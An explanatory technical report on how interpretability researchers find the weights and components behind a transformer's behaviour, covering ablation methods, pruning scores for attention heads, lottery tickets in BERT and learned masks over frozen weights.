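# Locating knowledge and computation in transformer weights: from pruning to circuit discovery

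## Weights, subnetworks and circuits: the basic ideas

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has about 124 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. This report is about how to find which weights produce behaviour like this.

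Researchers cannot tell where a model stores knowledge or performs a computation by reading its weights directly, so they switch off parts of the trained model and observe how its output changes. The results depend on how large the parts are, how researchers switch them off, and whether they are looking for parts that are necessary for a behaviour or parts that are sufficient for it.

### The parts of a transformer

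The model first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. From then on it carries one running vector per token position, the residual stream, through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small). Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). A block reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write layer $i$ compactly as

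$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block, $m$ is the output of the MLP block and $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding. After the last layer one more matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token. The final vector is thus the embedding plus everything that any block has added on the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because it is a plain sum, a block in layer 2 can affect a block in layer 9 directly, whatever the layers between them do. (Each block also rescales the vector before reading it, a detail that can wait.)

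An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Heads move information from one token position to another. Each has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly position $i$ attends to each position $j$, a number written $A_{ij}$. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head picks up there and in what form it adds it to the stream:

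$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Textbooks usually describe multi-head attention as concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, so one can remove a single head from the sum without changing the others.

The MLP block works on one position at a time. Its first matrix maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. Each number passes through a nonlinear function, and a second matrix maps the list back to the width of the stream. The entries of the long list are the neurons. If neuron $k$ has the value $n_k$ after the nonlinear function and $w_k$ is its column in the second matrix, the block's output is the sum of the products $n_k w_k$, plus a constant.

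### Weights and activations

The matrices are weights, which stay fixed after training. The attention strengths, the neuron values and the stream are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt and position. Any knowledge a model has before it receives a prompt must be stored in its weights, because nothing else persists between prompts. But a weight acts only by multiplying an activation, so when a neuron's value is 0, its outgoing weights contribute nothing, however large they are.

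Pruning mostly deletes weights or whole components, which changes the model on all inputs. Activation patching leaves the weights unchanged and instead overwrites an activation with its value from another input, then measures how the output changes. The overwrite affects only a single run, and the experimenter can confine it to one token position.

### Masks, granularity and circuits

A mask assigns a one to each part of the model that is kept and a zero to each part that is not. The parts marked with a one form a subnetwork, and the fraction kept is their share of all the maskable parts. The model's weights stay frozen at their trained values, even when an algorithm learns the mask by gradient descent.

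The size of the unit is the mask's granularity. The same zero removes very different things at different sizes:

| Unit | What a zero in the mask removes | What stays | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | One entry of a matrix, linking one input number to one output number | All other links of the same neuron or head | About 85 million in the blocks |
| Neuron | One product $n_k w_k$ in an MLP block's output | The block's other neurons | 36,864 |
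| Head | Everything one head adds to the stream, at every position | The layer's other heads and its MLP block | 144 |
| Edge | One component's output as an input to one later component | Both components and their other connections | About 32,000 |

The meaning of "neuron" varies a little. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) also mask "neurons" in attention blocks, where they use the word for a column of any weight matrix in the block.

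Edges are defined by treating the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads another's output. The count of 32,000 edges comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It far exceeds the number of heads because the additive stream connects each component to every later layer. If a head in layer 3 feeds both a head in layer 7 and the MLP block in layer 10, masking the head cuts both connections, while masking one edge cuts only that connection. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use the finest granularity and count every nonzero weight as an edge.

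A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect object identification task with Mary and John.

Researchers who study heads and whole MLP blocks will tend to find stable components that many tasks share, while those who study single neurons will tend to find task-specific components that change from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once from heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 units per model) and once from single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208). For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as the circuit. They then measured what share of each prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half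 of the task's prompts. The median was 88.6% with heads and blocks and 3.9% with neurons. With heads and blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

### Three ways to remove a part

Ablating a part means removing its contribution. Later blocks still require a vector in its place, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the output has to be replaced with some value. Three replacements are common.

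Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, just as a mask over weights sets the dropped weights to zero. It assumes that zero means "no information". Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Zero ablation removes both this average and the variation around it, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains.

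Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, so it removes only the variation. It relies on the average being neutral and on the reference set varying in the right respects. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but not the fact that one name occurs twice. The average can also be a value that never occurs. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) repeats an example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle and whose mean is the centre.

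Resample ablation replaces a part's value with the value it takes on another input. That input is either random or corrupted, meaning a prompt that is matched to the original (clean) one but does not elicit the behaviour. The inserted value is one the model really produces, but it carries information about the other prompt, and the test detects only what differs between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but will miss any that register that the sentence is about a political leader, since that is true of both prompts.

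Replacing a component's output deletes information about the input, but the new value can also mislead later components, an effect that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls spoofing. To separate the two, the paper searches for the constant that does the least damage as a replacement. A constant contains no information about the input, so any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled values must be spoofing. For the median head or MLP block on the Mary-and-John task, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the damage measured by these standard methods came from spoofing.

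*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling disagree completely about the same neurons.

### Sufficient and necessary

A part is sufficient for a behaviour if ablating everything else preserves the behaviour. It is necessary if ablating only that part destroys the behaviour. A part can meet either condition without meeting the other.

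A hypothetical model has two heads, A and B, that each add 1 to a score, and its answer is correct when the score is at least 1. Ablating a head here means replacing its contribution with zero.

| Heads kept | Score | Right if the threshold is 1 | Right if the threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A only | 1 | Yes | No |
| B only | 1 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 0 | No | No |

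With the threshold at 1, either head alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A search for the smallest subnetwork that still gives the right answer has two correct results, A and B, which share no parts. An experimenter who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither does anything.

If the threshold is 2 instead, both heads are necessary, neither is sufficient, and the only smallest subnetwork is the pair. The heads' weights and outputs haven't changed, so whether a head is necessary depends on what the rest of the network does with its output.

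The kind of ablation matters even in a model this small. Suppose each of the two heads adds 1 to the score when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the model produces a plural verb when the score is 1 or more. If half the prompts are plural, mean ablation replaces each head's output with 0.5. With both heads ablated, the score is always 1, so the model always produces a plural verb. It gets every plural prompt right and every singular prompt wrong, but an experimenter who tested only plural prompts would miss the errors.

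Heimersheim and Nanda call the arrangement an OR gate when the heads are interchangeable and an AND gate when both are needed. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output contains every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. It can be any of that gate's edges, so ten separate OR gates with two inputs each would allow 1,024 equally small circuits. Chen and colleagues add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. The two heads look like an ADDER gate if the experimenter records the score and not just the answer, because removing A lowers the score from 2 to 1.

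Mueller compares the OR case to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still break if either rock were taken away. He concedes that in real networks several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable, and that nobody had yet shown the pure case in a large language model. Wang and colleagues did find something close to it in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads that normally do not copy the name to the output start to do so when the main heads are knocked out. Such compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the rest was still detectable.

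Networks other than the toy example can also have more than one correct circuit for a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the candidate circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively and found several that reproduced the behaviour with zero error. In Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. It seems safer to speak of "a" subnetwork for a behaviour than "the" subnetwork, unless someone has looked for others and found none.

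### Why a neuron may be too coarse

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they take part in several unrelated functions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes superposition as an explanation. The paper uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if the features' directions overlap.

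"Toy Models of Superposition" trains small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored more of them, with some interference. This can work if the five features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Fully activating one feature then produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the two directions further away. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and adding a small negative constant before it removes the 0.31. The readings are less accurate when two neighbouring features are active at once, but this seldom happens when features are rare.

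This is a problem for anyone who masks neurons, because removing a neuron for its part in one function also damages the others. Lepori and colleagues note that interpreting an ablation as the removal of one computed quantity assumes that the ablated circuit does nothing else, which they call "unlikely to be completely true". Heads and MLP blocks are even more prone to this problem because they bundle many neurons or dimensions. One response is to study single weights, and another is to replace neurons with learned features. But neurons may still be suitable units. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully accounted for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, a description about as compact as the one learned features gave. The result depended on where they measured, since circuits built from the neuron values inside the block were about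 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the block's output.

Pruning came before circuit discovery. A score for ranking attention heads appeared in 2019, and a method for learning masks over a frozen model followed in 2021. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand in 2022. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated that kind of search and also adapted the head score and the learned mask to find circuits.

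## Pruning scores as a measure of what attention heads do (1988–2020)

Engineers prune a network to make it smaller and faster, so they need to know which parts they can remove with little damage. Deleting each part in turn and measuring the damage takes a full evaluation per part, so most pruning methods use a score that estimates the damage with less computation. From 2019, researchers applied such scores to attention heads, partly to save computation and partly to learn what the heads do.

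### Early scores for units and weights

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), defined the relevance of a unit (an input or a neuron) as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To estimate this without deleting anything, they imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ on the unit's output, equal to 1 in the normal network and 0 when the unit is gone. The slope of the error $E$ at $\alpha_i = 1$ then predicts what happens if the gate goes all the way down:

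$$\rho_i = E_{\alpha_i=0} - E_{\alpha_i=1} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}$$

One backward pass, which training already uses to compute gradients, gives this slope for every unit. The estimate is exact only if the error changes linearly between the two settings.

Mozer and Smolensky (1988) pruned networks to understand what they had learned as well as to compress them. In one test, input A alone determined the answer, while input B had a 0.6 correlation with it. The trained weights followed the correlations (3.15 for A, 1.23 for B). Yet removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input barely changed it, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much a network relies on an input.

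The slope can also mislead, especially in a well-trained network. Turning a unit's gate down by 1% has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights by 1%, and at a minimum of the training error, no small change to the weights alters the error to first order. As training nears a minimum, every unit's slope therefore approaches zero, whether or not the unit matters. Mozer and Smolensky found a version of this problem in a network with one hidden unit for a rule and another for a single exception. When they computed the scores from the squared error, which training minimised, the exception's unit scored slightly higher than the rule's (0.033 against 0.029). When they still trained on the squared error but computed the scores from the absolute error, the rule's unit scored 1.49 and the exception's 0.17.

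Around 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored single weights and used the curvature of the error instead of its slope. If each weight $u_i$ changes by $\delta u_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

where the $g_i$ are slopes and the $h_{ij}$ second derivatives. At a minimum the slopes are zero, so the first sum vanishes. The method also drops the third sum, which amounts to assuming that the damage from deleting two weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each. Deleting a weight means $\delta u_i = -u_i$, which leaves a score of $h_{ii}u_i^2/2$. A small weight can thus matter if the error curves steeply around it. *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a later method described in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, starts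 from the same complaint, that pruning by size often deletes the wrong weights.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 free parameters that recognised handwritten digits. The summed scores predicted the rise in error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the predictions became less accurate because the interactions between weights, which the score leaves out, were too large.

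### A score for attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put such a gate on every attention head in two transformers. The first translates English into French, with a six-layer encoder that reads the English and a six-layer decoder that writes the French. Each attention block has 16 heads, and each decoder layer has two blocks, one for the French written so far and one for the encoder's output (encoder-decoder attention). The second model is BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and was trained to fill in masked words. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

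They gave each head $h$ a mask variable $\xi_h$, so that an attention block computes

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_h \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

Setting $\xi_h$ to 0 removes the head's output, which is called zero ablation. The first experiment removed each of the encoder's 96 heads in turn and measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The full model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those improved it. Removing any one head lowered the score by at most 0.53 points.

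"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (2019) also reduced one layer at a time to its best head. Performance barely fell for most layers, and no BERT layer showed a significant loss, but reducing the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU points. These results somewhat understate the losses, because the paper used the same test set to choose the best head and to score it. When it chose the heads on separate data, the loss for that layer rose to 18.89 points, and half of the translation model's layers showed a significant drop.

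To remove heads from the whole model together, Michel and colleagues needed a ranking, since nobody can try every combination. They used the average sensitivity of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ to the mask variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The loss depends on $\xi_h$ only through the product $z_h = \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$. By the chain rule,

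$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \left(\frac{\partial z_h}{\partial \xi_h}\right)^{\!T}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial z_h} = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^T\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial z_h}$$

In the unpruned model $\xi_h = 1$, so $z_h$ is just the head's output, and

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^T\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

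A head scores high if its output is large in a direction to which the loss is sensitive. The score is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate applied to a head instead of a unit, with an absolute value added.

The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling. If a head's derivative is −2 on one sentence, where it helps, and +2 on another, where it hurts, the plain average is 0 and the average absolute value is 2. In a trained model the cancellation would be nearly complete, because scaling $\xi_h$ is the same as scaling the head's output matrix $W_O$, and training has already driven the average gradient of that matrix towards zero. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value "crucial". But it also removes the sign, so $I_h$ can't be used to tell a head that helps from one that hurts.

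They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. Removing about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's caused no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Ranking heads by $I_h$ even worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. Encoder-decoder attention was again the most sensitive to pruning. Translation quality collapsed once more than 60% of those heads were gone, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either type of self-attention.

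Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning throughout the training of a smaller German-English model. During the first two epochs (passes through the training data), quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the heads mattered about equally. From epoch 10 on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while the model kept 85–90% of its score. Conmy and colleagues later used the importance score $I_h$ to look for circuits.

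### What the surviving heads attend to

A ranking of heads doesn't describe what each one does. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined heads' attention patterns before pruning. In translation models with 48 encoder heads, the important heads tended to have one of three roles. Positional heads attended most to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed a grammatical relation clearly more often than a fixed-position guess would. In the English-Russian model, the best verb-to-object head picked out the object in 78% of cases, against 41% for the guess. Rare-word heads attended mostly to the rarest words in a sentence, and every model had one in its first layer.

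To test whether the other heads mattered, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate and trained the gates by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping them open. Removing 38 of the English-Russian model's 48 encoder heads lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU points. A model for film subtitles lost 0.25 points with four encoder heads left. With 17 heads left, every role was still present, which supports the view that these are the roles translation needs.

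The surviving heads may not have had those roles before pruning. The encoder's weights kept training while the gates closed, and Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" as heads disappeared, with positional heads beginning to track syntax as well. A role found in a pruned model may therefore have belonged to a different head in the original.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, went below the level of the head and scored each link between two tokens. Their score for the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ in a head is

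$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij} = A_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ scales all attention in the layer from nothing up to its actual strength. In practice they averaged the slope at 20 points along the way. This can detect a link whose effect has levelled off at full strength, which a single slope would miss. In fine-tuned BERT, a good deal of attention went to the separator token between sentences, yet those links received little attribution.

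Hao and colleagues call these links edges and build trees from the strongest ones. Their edges connect tokens, whereas the edges of a computational graph connect components. A tree can show that one token's position uses information from another's, but it does not show which later head or MLP block uses the result.

Hao and colleagues also scored whole heads by their strongest link, averaged over examples. With 10% of BERT's heads left, MNLI accuracy was about 60% using this ranking and about 40% using $I_h$ (random guessing gives about 33%). The important heads were much the same in three tasks that compare two sentences, but different in sentiment classification. They also inserted word patterns with high attribution into other examples, without any pruning. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.8%, which suggests that the links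 matter to the model's decisions.

### Lottery tickets in BERT

In 2019 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller "winning ticket" that can train alone to about the same accuracy in about the same number of steps. The usual way to find one is to train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeat. The result is a mask and the starting weights. Because the trained values are discarded, the test measures what the remaining part can learn and gives little evidence of what it computed in the trained network.

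Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, started from BERT's pre-trained weights. They found tickets for ten language tasks and for masked-word prediction itself, keeping between 10% and 60% of the weights. On MNLI, a ticket with 30% of the weights reached 82.6% accuracy, about the same as the full model's 82.4%. A random mask of the same size reached only 67.5%, and the ticket's mask applied to random weights reached 61.0%, so both the choice of weights and their pre-trained values mattered.

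Most tickets did not transfer well. When each ticket kept 30% of the weights, only three of the eleven source tasks produced tickets that matched other tasks' own tickets on more than two of those tasks. The ticket for masked-word prediction did so on every other task. These results don't establish that each task has its own weights, though. The masks for the fine-tuned tasks overlapped heavily, and with a loss of up to 2.5 points allowed, the tickets of seven tasks transferred to at least half of the others.

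The choice of which parts to keep mattered much less for heads and MLP blocks than for single weights. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, extended $I_h$ to whole MLP blocks and pruned fine-tuned BERT for as long as it kept 90% of its performance. They compared the surviving "good" subnetwork with two others of the same size, a random one and a "bad" one built from the discarded parts, with some surviving parts added where there were too few. They reset all three to the pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again. The random subnetworks mostly matched the good ones. The bad ones averaged 0.67 over nine tasks, about the same as a respectable older type of model (0.68). When single weights were pruned instead, the bad subnetworks scored only 0.51.

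The good subnetworks were also unstable. Across five fine-tuning runs on the same task that differed only in random seed, pruning kept quite different heads (agreement of 0.15 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Most heads had similarly low scores, so small differences decided which were pruned. The heads that survived every run did not tend to have the varied attention patterns that could carry linguistic information. This appears to conflict with Voita and colleagues' finding that specialised heads survive pruning. Both results may hold for the models studied, since the models and pruning methods differ and Prasanna and colleagues sorted attention patterns only coarsely.

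### Redundant heads and the heads a task needs most

If removing a head does no harm, the head may be idle or may duplicate another head's work. Neither deleting heads one at a time nor computing $I_h$ can distinguish these cases. In the previous section's example of two heads that can stand in for each other, deleting either one does no harm. Slightly reducing either one's output while both are present also changes nothing, so both have an $I_h$ of zero. Michel and colleagues were careful to call most heads "redundant given the rest of the model".

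Prasanna and colleagues found evidence that the number of heads that can be pruned depends on the rest of the model. When they pruned only heads, 22% of the heads remained at the end, compared with 49% when they pruned the MLP blocks too. Pruning the MLP blocks would not make an idle head useful, so many of the heads removed in the first experiment must have been doing something that the intact blocks could compensate for. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also finds surplus heads in a simplified theoretical model of attention, where roughly one head per hidden feature has to stay and the others can be removed.

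Removing the heads that a task needs most, instead of those it needs least, can reveal more about what heads do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained BERT on five tasks at once, ranked its heads by $I_h$ separately for each task, and removed the top 30% for one task at a time. If the tasks rely on different heads, performance on each task should drop most when its own top-ranked heads are removed.

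| Task (accuracy in %) | Nothing removed | Random 30% removed | Another task's top 30% removed (average of four) | Own top 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 83.9 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 87.6 | 85.4 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 90.3 | 85.1 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| AG News (topic) | 94.5 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.1 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

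Performance on every task fell most when the task's own top-ranked heads were removed, so there is some specialisation. But on every task except AG News, removing the heads on another task's list caused most of that drop. MNLI fell 19.6 points when the heads came from another task's list and 25.7 points when they came from its own. The top-ranked heads seem to be largely general-purpose, much as Li and Subramani later found for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks.

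Li and colleagues express the extra damage as a share of unpruned performance, and it averages about 7% here. In separate experiments on pairs of tasks, they called the specialisation distinct only if the extra damage reached 10%, which it did for BERT in four of ten pairs. They regard their results as a lower bound because they used only one importance score and removed all the heads at once. The extra damage was smaller when the two tasks were more similar. It was also small for most pairs when they froze BERT and trained only the output layers. Fine-tuning the whole model raised it by 6.32 percentage points on average. Much of the specialisation they measured therefore came from fine-tuning, and BERT's pre-trained heads had rather little of it.

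## Learned masks on frozen weights: subnetwork probing and tests of modularity (2018–2025)

Importance scores can overlook parts that substitute for one another. A learned mask avoids this because training searches for a set of parts that can do a task together without the rest. Voita and colleagues learned gates this way, but they trained the encoder's weights at the same time. Other researchers have trained masks over frozen weights to test whether a network has separate parts for separate functions, and whether a language model has already learned a property such as part of speech.

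### How to train a mask

Let $w$ be the frozen weights and $m$ the mask, with one entry $m_i$ per weight. The aim is a small mask that does the task well, so the algorithm has to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\, m \odot w)\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error on the task and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own mask entry. The sum counts the weights kept, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping one. Without that price, nothing would push out the weights that the task does not use.

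Plain gradient descent can't learn a binary mask directly because it moves in small steps, while a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Trying every mask is impractical, since even 20 weights allow more than a million. Giving each weight a real-valued score and keeping the weight if its score is positive doesn't solve the problem, because raising a score from 0.3 to 0.4 changes neither the mask nor the loss. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) explain in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* that the step function that turns scores into a mask has a derivative of zero everywhere, so there is no slope to follow. A mask that can take any value between 0 and 1 could rescale the weights, which Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) warn in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* might change the function the network performs. The usual methods therefore soften the mask only during training.

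Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, make each mask entry a random number and train its distribution, the hard concrete distribution. On every pass, the algorithm draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each weight and computes

$$S = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\right)\right), \qquad Z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big)$$

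Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\theta$ is the parameter that training adjusts, and $\beta$ is a constant called the temperature. $S$ can come close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either. The second formula stretches its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the mask value $Z$ is often exactly 0 or 1.

For example, when $U = 0.5$, the logarithm is zero. If $\beta = 2/3$ and $\theta = 2$, then $S = \sigma(3) = 0.953$, which stretches to 1.043 and clips to a mask of 1. If $\theta = -2$ instead, then $S = 0.047$, which stretches to −0.043 and clips to a mask of 0.

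At these two points the mask is flat again, so a small change in $\theta$ has no effect. Drawing $U$ at random solves this because some draws put the mask strictly between 0 and 1, where a small change in $\theta$ does change the loss. With $\theta = 2$, this happens whenever $U$ is between about 0.03 and 0.40.

The count of kept weights needs a smooth replacement too. Louizos and colleagues use the probability that each mask value is not zero, which has a simple formula:

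$$P(Z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\theta - \beta \log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

The sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities (or their average, in some later work). With $\beta = 2/3$, a weight with $\theta = 2$ adds 0.97 to the sum and one with $\theta = -2$ adds 0.40, so the penalty keeps lowering $\theta$ unless the task loss counteracts it.

Csordás and colleagues use a Gumbel-sigmoid instead. It adds the same kind of noise to a learned score $l$ and passes the result through a sigmoid to get a number $s$, but then rounds $s$ to 0 or 1 instead of stretching and cutting it:

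$$b = \big[\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5} - s\big]_{\text{stop}} + s$$

The label "stop" means that the backward pass treats the bracket as a constant. If $s = 0.7$, the bracket is 0.3 and the mask value $b$ is exactly 1, but the gradient is that of $s$, as if there had been no rounding. This is called a straight-through gradient. The chance of keeping the weight is $\sigma(l)$, so a score of 2 keeps it on 88% of passes. Louizos and colleagues had rejected the approach because ignoring the rounding biases the gradient. Csordás and colleagues reply that each path to a mask score contains only one rounding step, so the errors can't build up from layer to layer.

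Continuous sparsification, a method from Savarese and colleagues, uses a deterministic mask $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is a learned score and $\beta$ grows during training. A larger $\beta$ makes the mask sharper, the reverse of its effect in the hard concrete formula. A score of 0.05 gives a mask of 0.51 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.99995 when $\beta = 200$, and a score of −0.05 ends up just as close to 0. Because the mask is deterministic, the network gives the same output for the same input on every pass, unlike a network that samples a new mask each time. Savarese and colleagues trained the weights along with the mask to make a smaller network. Researchers who wanted to examine a trained model used the same method but froze the weights.

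### Separate functions and repeated functions

Csordás and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks become modular without being designed to be. They looked for specialisation, where very different functions use different weights, and for reuse, where a function needed in two places uses the same weights in both. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and trained a mask on one part of the task. They then inverted the mask to remove exactly the weights it had kept. The original mask shows whether those weights are sufficient for that part of the task, and the inverted mask shows whether they are necessary.

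The specialisation test was to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give only the last two digits of the answer, with an extra input that specified the operation. The networks tested were a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. The mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition. The two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers, which both operations have to use, than in the hidden layers. With only its addition weights, the feedforward network got 100% of additions and no multiplications right, and it tended to return the sum when the input specified multiplication.

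The inverted masks gave a less tidy picture:

| Network | Weights removed | Addition correct (%) | Multiplication correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for addition | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | Those for multiplication | 20 | 17 |
| LSTM | Those for addition | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Those for multiplication | 1 | 2 |

Only multiplication in the feedforward network still partly worked after the other operation's weights were removed. The networks had some specialised weights, but both operations also depended on shared ones.

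To test whether networks reuse weights for the same operation, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a feedforward network to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each. Each network learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights, although the same hidden weights could in principle have computed both sums. Removing the weights for the first sum left the LSTM with 2% accuracy on that sum and 100% on the second. The feedforward network scored 20% and 94%.

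To check whether the method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, so that the hidden layers received no information about which pair was in use. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. The researchers suspect that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights would have to route the data to the right place as well as transform it.

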